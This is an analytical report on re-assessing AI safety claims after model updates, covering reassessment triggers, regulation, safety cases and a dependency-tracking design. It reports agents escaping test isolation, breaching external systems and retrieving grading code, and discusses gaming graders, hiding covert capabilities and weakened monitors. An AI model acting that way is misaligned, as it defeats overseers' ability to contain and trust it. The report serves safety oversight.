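A new system prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its underlying ability. When Betley and colleagues added an instruction to answer in JSON, the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers. Claims about behavior therefore need retesting after a prompt change too.

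The case for retesting behavior after a weight change is strong, because even harmless data and a different random seed can change the results. There is less evidence about ability, because most of these experiments measured what models were willing to do. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did measure ability on the tasks they trained for, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school math rose from 45.9% to 68.5%. Fine-tuning on computer security could plausibly improve a model's hacking in the same way. Fine-tuning on customer-service conversations is much less likely to, so C1 is a better candidate for a carry-over argument than any claim about refusals, provided the original test didn't depend on the model's willingness to take part.

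A4, the assumption that the deployed model's outputs resemble those in the filter test, is a poor candidate for an assumption that survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a narrow task reduced some models' answers to single letters, which caused errors in the program that judged them, and an output filter could fail in the same way. This supports the version of the invented case in which A4 depends on the weights and fine-tuning undermines the top claim, T.

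## 2023 to 2026: rules on when an updated model must be assessed again

Developers and regulators mostly require a new assessment when a set trigger is reached, such as an increase in computing power or capability or the end of a fixed period, rather than working out which claims an update affects. Until then, the old assessment stands. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve AI companies. Nine of them, all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

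### The first triggers were numbers

The earliest policies of three leading developers relied on effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms.

| Policy | When the company planned to evaluate again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After effective compute more than doubled, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
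| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |

Such intervals only work with a safety buffer. Anthropic's tests were meant to show that a model would need six times more effective compute to become dangerous. The company repeated the tests after a fourfold increase, so a model that had only just passed would be tested again before it used up the buffer.

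Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that no available method could predict it with confidence (Anthropic's page of policy updates, 2026). The company had also finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the compute trigger.

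### What the companies' policies require now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic has to analyze a newly released model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic changes a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it promises to track the change and report it if it is noteworthy, generally in the next report.

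Each Risk Report covers the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a version is released just after that date, the next report could be about seven months away, and a version released and withdrawn between two of these dates might never appear in any report. An update might also be assessed in the system cards Anthropic publishes to describe new models at release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that has a "plausible chance of reaching ..." if no existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks. The framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers a change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes an existing report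 "no longer reasonably applicable".

Under a footnote, versions that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

This wording may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that threshold, but still linked to the 2025 framework.

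Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another one only if it meets two conditions:

- It has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
- Google DeepMind believes the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

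To check the first condition, the company examines checkpoints after further training, looking at features such as model size and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small gains can eventually trigger a new one.

### Rules in the European Union and California

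Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI applies the code. OpenAI will update its Model Report, which covers a model's risks and safeguards, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident.

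Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

An appendix to the code defines "similarly safe or safer" by comparison with a safe reference model, usually an earlier model that has been through the full risk assessment. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

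- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

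A model that qualifies is also exempt from independent outside evaluation for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or meet the full requirements for the new model.

This provision is a carry-over argument with fixed conditions. It records one dependency, since the newer model loses its exemption if there is a problem with the reference model. The third condition has the same weakness as an out-list, because a developer won't know of differences it hasn't looked for. The second is hard to apply when scores are noisy, and Fraser and colleagues found differences of nine percentage points between models trained in the same way.

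The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally takes on a model provider's legal duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, and the original is in the AI Act's highest-risk class, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

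California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide.

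OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet this requirement, but it doesn't explain there which modifications count as substantial. The framework's rule on updating reports applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Officials can't easily verify that a company has followed a rule if the company hasn't written it down. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

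### The case for triggers

Triggers take little work to apply. A developer can read the computation used for a fine-tune from its training logs, and OpenAI's footnote exempts it from repeating a full assessment each time it compresses a model. Skipping a repeat assessment is often justified. For example, OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses, so a fine-tune that only weakens refusals shouldn't affect the result.

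A numerical trigger is also clear enough to enforce. Because its policy set a deadline, Anthropic could report that it was three days late. Nobody could measure a developer's failure to record every dependency that exactly.

The best argument for reassessing on a fixed schedule is that it doesn't rely on anyone having recorded the right links. If a dependency record omits a link, the affected claim can stand indefinitely. A full reassessment every six months gives the developer another chance to find the mistake. It can also catch changes outside the model. In the invented cyber case, A1 (the test drew out the model's full ability) could prove false without any update if someone discovers better prompts. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by treating any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

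Most of the current wording is less clear than the early numbers. Companies decide for themselves what is "significantly" more capable or "materially" undermined. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes that framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic's experience suggests that the old numbers were less precise than they seemed, so restoring them would make the rules easier to enforce but might not make them better at detecting danger.

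### A small fine-tune under each rule

Suppose the developer in the invented case fine-tunes its model on 6,000 customer-service conversations of about 500 tokens each. The model has 100 billion parameters, and its original training took 10²⁵ operations. Its scores on general benchmarks stay the same, but it now refuses fewer harmful requests and phrases its answers in ways the output filter often misses. The old hacking score was low partly because the model refused some of the exercises. T, the claim that the model will not give serious help with a cyberattack, is now false.

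The fine-tune took 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 3,000,000), using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The Commission's limit for this model would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly two million times as much. The table assumes that every rule applies to the developer, except the Commission's, for which it assumes that a customer does the fine-tuning.

| Rule | Does this fine-tune trigger it? | An update that would |
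|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Not by compute, but the calendar requires new tests within three months | A training run with four times the effective compute |
| Anthropic, now | No separate analysis, so it may wait for the next Risk Report | A model significantly more capable of helping to make biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Ordinarily not, because the original model was below High | A fine-tune that clearly improves hacking ability |
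| Google DeepMind | No, because general capability hasn't risen | A version with much better coding skills that could bring it near the cyber threshold |
| EU code | Only if the developer realizes that its reasons no longer hold | Further training that materially changes capabilities and undermines the case for accepting the risk |
| Commission's rule for modifiers | No | A modification using more than a third of the original training computation |
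| SB 53 | Only if the developer considers the change substantial | A new frontier model |

The compute rules don't cover the fine-tune because they measure the amount of training rather than its effects. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior broadly with only 6,000 examples. The capability rules don't cover it because the model already had the ability, and the fine-tune made the model more likely to use it. OpenAI would probably have avoided this particular mistake in the original test by using a version that didn't refuse. Anthropic's trigger for a separate analysis wouldn't cover a gain in hacking ability alone, because cyber misuse isn't one of its three areas.

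The EU code comes closest to addressing the problem, because its trigger for updating the report concerns the reasons for accepting the risk. But the developer has to know that its evidence about the filter came from the old model's outputs. If nobody recorded that A4 (the deployed model's outputs resemble those in the filter test) depends on the weights, the developer may see no reason to update it.

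### When a trigger does fire

Suppose the same fine-tune also makes the model much better at writing code, and OpenAI's rule applies. The developer runs all the automated evaluations, including those for biology and self-improvement, and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The trigger doesn't show which claim lost its support, in this case C1 (the model lacks the ability), so the developer may repeat tests that have little to do with the change.

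The reassessment may also skip a test that matters. OpenAI keeps its evidence about safeguards in a separate report, and expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments with little new stress-testing. If a developer reused the old filter result, the evidence for C2 (the filter blocks such help) would still come from the previous model's outputs, even after what looked like a full reassessment. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests of the filter, but only if someone notices that they are needed.

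OpenAI's governance framework contains the beginnings of a more precise rule. The company says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". In the invented case, the developer could list a change to the weights after the filter test as one such condition in its justification for C2. The fine-tune would then trigger a new filter test, however little computation it used.

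## 2024 to 2026: safety cases for frontier models and their successors

Triggers determine when a developer has to reassess a model. How the developer argued for the old safety claims largely determines which of them can carry over. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues described three main arguments a developer can make: that the model isn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, that effective safeguards are in place, or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause such harm. They expected safety cases for the models of the time to use the first argument, because companies' safety policies already relied on it.

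In one sketch of a safety case, a model is safe enough if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. The developer tries to show this by testing whether the model crosses any of several capability "red lines". These tests can't directly measure a chance that small, so the argument also depends on the experts who decide where to set the red lines.

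The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view in *Safety cases at AISI*, which set out its research program. It considered capability tests sufficient for existing models, which lacked the abilities needed to cause an irreversible loss of human control. It didn't think anyone could yet write a full case for much more advanced models, so it planned to work with developers and research groups on sketches of such cases, even if they had to guess many of the details.

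By late 2026, the first argument no longer held in cybersecurity for the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. That same month, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold.

Developers lose the inability argument one subject at a time. According to the same system card, Anthropic's model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. But Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A safety case can therefore still rely on inability for new weapons, but it needs safeguards for known ones.

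In the invented cyber case, C1 (the model lacks the ability) would be false for such a model, and T would depend only on the output filter. The case would also be harder to maintain, because T would need new tests whenever the filter or the weights changed.

### Templates that use live evidence

Lee and colleagues designed their January 2026 templates for systems that keep changing. They argue that in older industries, a safety case changes little once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements. AI developers, by contrast, discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The templates combine standard types of claim, argument and evidence. Four longer patterns cover recurring problems, including how to update and redeploy a model.

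Lee and colleagues also outline three software tools. A builder updates the case after each round of design or testing, a validator helps regulators or auditors check it, and a registry stores the approved versions. The researchers want claims linked to live metrics, so new measurements reach the case without anyone rewriting it. For example, a claim about a filter could link to the share of test attacks the filter blocked that day.

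Live evidence keeps the numbers current but doesn't update the assumptions behind them, so it would not have exposed the problem in Google's training run with the misapplied penalty. Data from real users also arrive too late to support the decision to release. If a harm is rare and catastrophic, there may be no data about it until it happens.

The templates include comparative arguments, such as that a system is no worse than a baseline. These suit successor models, but the successor's claim then depends on the old model's claim, as with the reference models in the EU code. Small losses can also add up. If a developer compares each version only with the one before and tolerates a two-point rise in harmful answers, ten updates could add 20 points while passing every comparison.

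### What Anthropic's risk reports claim about later models

Anthropic has used several methods to decide which models a risk report covers. In its 2025 pilot report, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic also argued that this assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

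The February 2026 report claimed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research was very low. This wording extends the claim to weaker models, which is reasonable for a risk that requires great ability. It wouldn't work for a claim about refusals, because a weaker model may refuse less.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even for Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic planned to revise the report, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and promised another if the final changes materially affected its opinion. Each review therefore depends on a particular version of the report.

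Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable successor, got its own risk update. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but didn't consider them a significant danger at that level of capability. It said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models, so this part of the argument should not carry over to a much stronger model.

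Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims that cover Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. A separate section covers other models. Because the claims are numbered, readers can ask whether each one would still hold for a new model.

| Claim in the August report | What a new model would require |
|---|---|
| 1: The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | New tests of the new model |
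| 3.1: Experience with earlier models suggests that severe, widespread misalignment has not gone unnoticed | A reason to think the new model resembles the earlier ones |
| 3.3: The training processes used are somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment | A review of what changed in training |
| 3.4: Such misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment | A new assessment |
| 5: Safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment | Evidence that the new model is no better at evading the safeguards |

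Claim 3.1 is a carry-over argument. The report's list of limitations includes a defeater for it: capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights Claim 1, which is based on the models doing badly in tests of hiding their reasoning or actions. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, so Claim 1 plays much the same role as A2 in the invented case. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize the tests and hide those capabilities.

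The report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In three of these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment had a misconfigured internet connection, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access and that Anthropic discovered the problem only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

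The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another correction. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. This is revision in the AGM sense, so the gap casts doubt on safety claims about every model that relied on those classifiers during that time.

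### Reviews that arrive after the next model

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which casts doubt on an assumption that later assessments may have relied on.

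METR published this review on November 5, 83 days after the report. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and four days later it released version 5.2 of both models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A reviewer who finds a problem in an old safety case also has to know which newer cases build on it.

Outsiders can only partly trace how a later model affects the evidence behind a safety claim. METR had extensive access to private data for the review, which was part of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its wider study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions, but they can't check whether a later model affects the redacted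 evidence.

The August report's misalignment section received a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can find weak steps in its argument but cannot independently discover that a test went wrong.

### New results and old arguments in one system card

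Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much of an assessment a developer repeats for a successor. The two are the same model with different safeguards. The card reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, safety when acting as an agent, alignment, model welfare and general capabilities. Unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final version of the new model. All seven areas therefore have new results, but at least three of the four main risk assessments also reuse something from an earlier model.

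| Risk | New for 5.1 | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests of the model's capabilities | Fable 5's biological safeguards |
| Automated AI research | Internal measurements and a small number of tests by METR | The August report's analysis, and METR's knowledge of earlier models |
| Misalignment | An automated audit of behavior and monitoring of internal use | The August report's claims and core argument, with updates |
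| Cyberattacks | Four capability evaluations and tests of the safeguards | The kinds of exchange that the safeguards should block, with some changes |

Most of the measurements are new, and what carries over is mainly argument or safeguards. This is sensible as long as someone checks the assumptions that connect the new measurements to the old argument.

The card has a section on how well the cyber safeguards withstand attack, but none on how well the biological ones do. If Anthropic relied on older tests of the biological safeguards, it needed an assumption like A4, that the new model's outputs resemble those in the tests. It wouldn't need this assumption for a filter that reads only the user's request. The new model also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, which could leave more for the filters to catch.

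The misalignment assessment raises a similar question about Claim 1, which supports many of the other claims. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The result bears directly on Claim 1 but doesn't refute it. The card updates the August argument and keeps the overall risk at "low". A reader has to compare two long documents to see how far the new result weakens each claim.

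*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card for version 5.2 also presents its alignment risk assessment as a "delta", or list of changes. Listing only the changes saves work and makes them easy to find. But if an early document turns out to contain a mistake, someone has to check every later document that builds on it.

METR's outside support for the 5.1 assessment also relied on earlier evidence. In June, METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It concluded the model was probably in line with the existing trend. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

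The card describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's assessment of automated research. The two share much of their evidence, so METR's findings are only partly independent support. If Anthropic's benchmark scores were wrong, both assessments would be weaker. An ATMS label would show this shared assumption, as it did for A2 in the invented case.

Small changes also require manual tracing. Two days after the June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models recorded a change to one of the safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models that used the old version. It also removed the word "further" from one sentence and clarified that certain welfare concerns applied only to the old version. A search for the safeguard's name would probably find passages like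 these, but it would miss a claim that relied on the safeguard without naming it.

### Which claims rested on the affected tests?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI adds, in an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

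Changed settings can affect any test that uses them before someone restores the originals. To find those tests, the company needs to know when each test ran and which settings it used. Without input manifests, the company might have to discard or repeat every result from that period.

The exposure of the grading code matters mainly for later tests. A model that has had access to the code, or that later trains on a transcript containing it, may learn to satisfy the grader without doing what the test is meant to measure. Every result from that grader therefore depends on the assumption that the model has not had access to the code. That assumption may not hold for every model, so the record should list it separately for each one.

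Whether a scoring error undermines a safety claim also depends on whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous. If an agent uses the grading code to raise its score on a hacking test but still scores below the danger threshold, the claim that it lacks dangerous hacking ability survives, because its real ability is probably lower. The same cheating on an honesty test would undermine the safety claim, because a high score there supports the claim. Using the code to lower the hacking score would also undermine the claim that the model lacks the ability.

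The incident also disproved the assumption that a model can't alter its own test, an assumption few developers would think to list. Results from the same test environment are worth rechecking even if nobody finds evidence of tampering, starting with those for models capable enough to have tampered.

### Safety cases for training

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability is complex in unpredictable ways, making it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

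*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), summarizes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training frontier models. Under the guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. Companies should also be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can remove the effects of its outputs if necessary.

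This last recommendation amounts to a dependency record that connects models to one another. Suppose a developer discovers in October that model M is misaligned. M wrote some of the training data for model N in June and graded N's honesty test in August. The two uses cause different problems:

- The test result loses its support because the grader is unreliable. A trustworthy grader can mark the same answers again, and N's weights don't have to change.
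- The training data may have changed N itself. Deleting the data protects only future models, so the developer has to retrain N from a checkpoint that predates the data or test N for the behavior found in M.

Reading M's data might not be enough, as the number-sequence experiment showed. If N has since generated data for a third model, the developer has to follow that link too.

The same record would be useful when a model is merely unreliable, like the grader that mislabeled single-letter answers. Nobody knows in advance which models will turn out to be faulty, so it would make sense to record these links for all of them from the start.

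Safeguards can also depend on one another. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, describes OpenAI's August plans to have automated investigators examine models' reasoning and actions and, during reinforcement learning, to discourage deception and attempts to get around safeguards. If that training shapes the models' written reasoning, it could make the investigators less reliable. A safety case that counts monitoring and training as separate protections should record this possible link.

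### Does the name promise too much?

Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers on frontier models have borrowed the idea of a safety case without enough of the engineering practice behind it. Supporters cite the success of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, which Feakins and colleagues consider a reason to use them for frontier models only if researchers also adopt the relevant techniques.

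Feakins and colleagues compare frontier models with aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Many safety cases for frontier models rely instead on the developer's failure to find problems before release. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another.

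One of their less important objections is that the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues supports a claim with evidence without an argument in between. CAE permits this when the step is obvious, and a developer could fix it by adding a sentence of explanation.

The main reply is that frontier models lack the precise specifications and known ways of failing that the older methods need. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally start from these, while a frontier model's capabilities emerge from training. AISI adds that every approach to controlling very capable models still depends on open research questions. A developer can't use a model's design to explain why it is safe if nobody understands the design well enough.

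This is a good answer to the demand for the same level of proof, but it doesn't excuse poor maintenance. A developer can record which weights, settings and grader produced a result, and trace which claims a change affects, without understanding the neural network. OpenAI's guidelines address another part of the criticism by bringing safety arguments into training.

Claims about training could also make a safety case easier to maintain. If a safety claim rests entirely on tests of a finished model, the developer has to retest each new version to support it. A claim that rests partly on how the developer trained the model, like Anthropic's Claim 3.3, may keep some of its support if the developer trains the next version the same way. It would still need new tests, since even models trained with identical recipes can get different safety scores.

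## A dependency record taken through four changes

A developer could keep a dependency record for the invented cyber case using existing methods. Release software can compute hashes of the weights and other files, and *Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993) contains complete working programs for both kinds of truth maintenance system. The record below combines these methods with ideas from safety engineering. The record and its numbers are invented and don't describe any company's practice.

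### What each entry contains

| Field | What it holds | Example: the entry for C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement about one version | Weights W1 lack the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack |
| Evidence | Results that support the claim | E1: W1 solved 10 of 100 hacking exercises, and the limit was 25 |
| Hashes | The weights, prompt, filter and test code behind each result | Weights W1, test code H1, no system prompt or filter |
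| Date | When the test ran | March 3 |
| Assumptions | Statements the claim relies on without proof | A1: the test drew out the model's full ability |
| Defeaters | Recorded doubts, each marked open or answered | "The model refused some exercises": answered, because the testers read the transcripts and found no refusals |
| Owner | The person who has to respond if the claim loses support | The head of cyber testing |

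The entry needs hashes because a model's name doesn't identify a version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new versions of models, but the July versions of those models stayed in use in two products, Codex and Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* uses the latest versions of earlier models for comparison, so their scores can differ slightly from those OpenAI published at launch.

The wording of a claim also needs a version number. In February 2026, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, to match an earlier commitment. The change affects which successors the commitment covers.

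A model can also have more than one parent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that developers sometimes merge several models into one. The record should list every parent of each set of weights, along with any model that generated its training data.

At first, the program treats every result as dependent on every part of the system. An engineer can remove a link only by entering a reason. E1 doesn't depend on the filter, for example, because the testers sent the exercises straight to the model. If nobody reviews a link, it stays in place and may cause a false alarm, but it can't make the program miss a claim that has lost its support.

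### The carry-over rule

Evidence from an old version supports a claim about a new version only through a carry-over argument, which explains why the claim should still hold and needs its own evidence. Saying that the fine-tune was small isn't enough, since 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behavior broadly. A partial re-test or a measured comparison of the two versions could be enough. The argument gets its own entry, with the old and new hashes, and it has to start from the version the developer tested. Otherwise, a series of small changes could each pass a comparison with the previous version, even if they added up to a large change.

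Developers already argue this way, though less formally. In July 2026, Anthropic supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, finds it reasonable that Anthropic treated Opus 5 as crossing the capability thresholds that earlier models had crossed, but not those that the roughly similar Mythos had not crossed.

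*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives a similar example. A company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together might show that Opus is safe and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet, instead of starting again for each model.

A comparison like this depends on the claim about the reference model. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog post about that system card, largely accepts the comparison but criticizes Anthropic for using it to skip much of the manual testing. The post also raises the possibility of double counting, because Anthropic had held back the stronger model, Mythos, as too dangerous to release. If the reference model was never safe enough for public use, showing that the new model is no more capable doesn't show that it is safe enough either. This mistake would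 be visible in the record if the reference claim included the setting it applied to.

The rule also affects tests that use a special copy of the model. For example, OpenAI's test version that almost never refuses has different weights from the version customers use, so their hashes never match. The developer therefore needs a carry-over argument starting with the first release. That argument is easy to make, because training a model to refuse is unlikely to teach it to hack.

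In some cases a proof could replace the re-test. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the current weights in which every set of weights meets a chosen score. If training moves the weights outside the region, the method moves them back in, so the guarantee holds whatever the training data contained. They demonstrated this on small image classifiers and on single layers added to larger models that they left otherwise unchanged. In deeper networks the bounds get looser, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. The proof covers only the chosen score on a finite sample, and extends to other inputs only with a stated probability. A developer can't yet use it to carry C1 over to a fine-tuned frontier model.

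### The update procedure

```
when the system, a test, an assumption or a defeater changes:
    for each release in service or planned:
        for each claim, starting with the lowest:
            if accepted evidence shows the claim is false:
                status = contradicted
            else if the claim has a valid justification:
                status = supported
            else:
                status = unsupported
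    tell the owner of every claim whose status changed

a justification is valid for a release if:
    every claim on its list is supported
    every assumption on its list still stands
    no open defeater applies to it or to its evidence
    each piece of evidence matches the release's hashes
        for the parts it depends on, or reaches them
        through a supported carry-over argument
```

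The order works because the program rejects any justification that would create a loop. A "contradicted" status doesn't spread from a claim to the claims it supports, so if C1 is contradicted, T can still be supported by C2.

De Kleer distinguishes between statements that have no support now but may gain some later, and statements that no consistent set of assumptions will ever support. "Contradicted" is less final than the second category, because the evidence against a claim can turn out to be wrong.

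The developer should run the procedure on a planned release before deploying it. The EU code, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a similar rule. If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated Model Report, the company must finish the report and the full risk assessment before it releases the change.

An unsupported top claim doesn't always mean the developer should cancel a release. If attackers have already bypassed the filter and obtained serious help, T is contradicted for the current release, and a replacement whose T is merely unsupported may well be safer.

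### The starting record

The hash comparison replaces A2 and A3, the assumptions that the deployed weights and filter are the tested ones. A4, the assumption that the deployed model's outputs resemble those in the filter test, becomes a claim that depends on the old weights.

| Entry | Content | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | W1 solved 10 of 100 hacking exercises | Weights |
| E2 | Filter F1 blocked all 3,000 harmful answers in a stored set | Filter |
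| E3 | A sample of W1's answers resembled the stored answers | Weights and system prompt |
| A4 | The deployed model's outputs resemble the stored answers | E3 |
| C1 | The model lacks the ability | E1 and A1 |
| C2 | The filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful answers | E2 and A4 |
| T | The model will not give serious help | C1 or C2 |

C2 now contains a number, so that a later test can show whether the claim still holds. The system prompt stays the same throughout. These are the results of the four changes:

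| Situation | Release | A4 | C1 | C2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | W1, F1 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 1. Fine-tune | W2, F1 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| 2. New filter | W1, F2 | Supported | Supported | Unsupported | Supported through C1 |
| 3. Flaw found in E1 | W1, F1 | Supported | Unsupported | Supported | Supported through C2 |
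| 3. Flaw found in E1 | W1, F2 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| 4. Rollback, no flaw found | W1, F1 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 4. Rollback after the flaw | W1, F1 | Supported | Unsupported | Supported | Supported through C2 |

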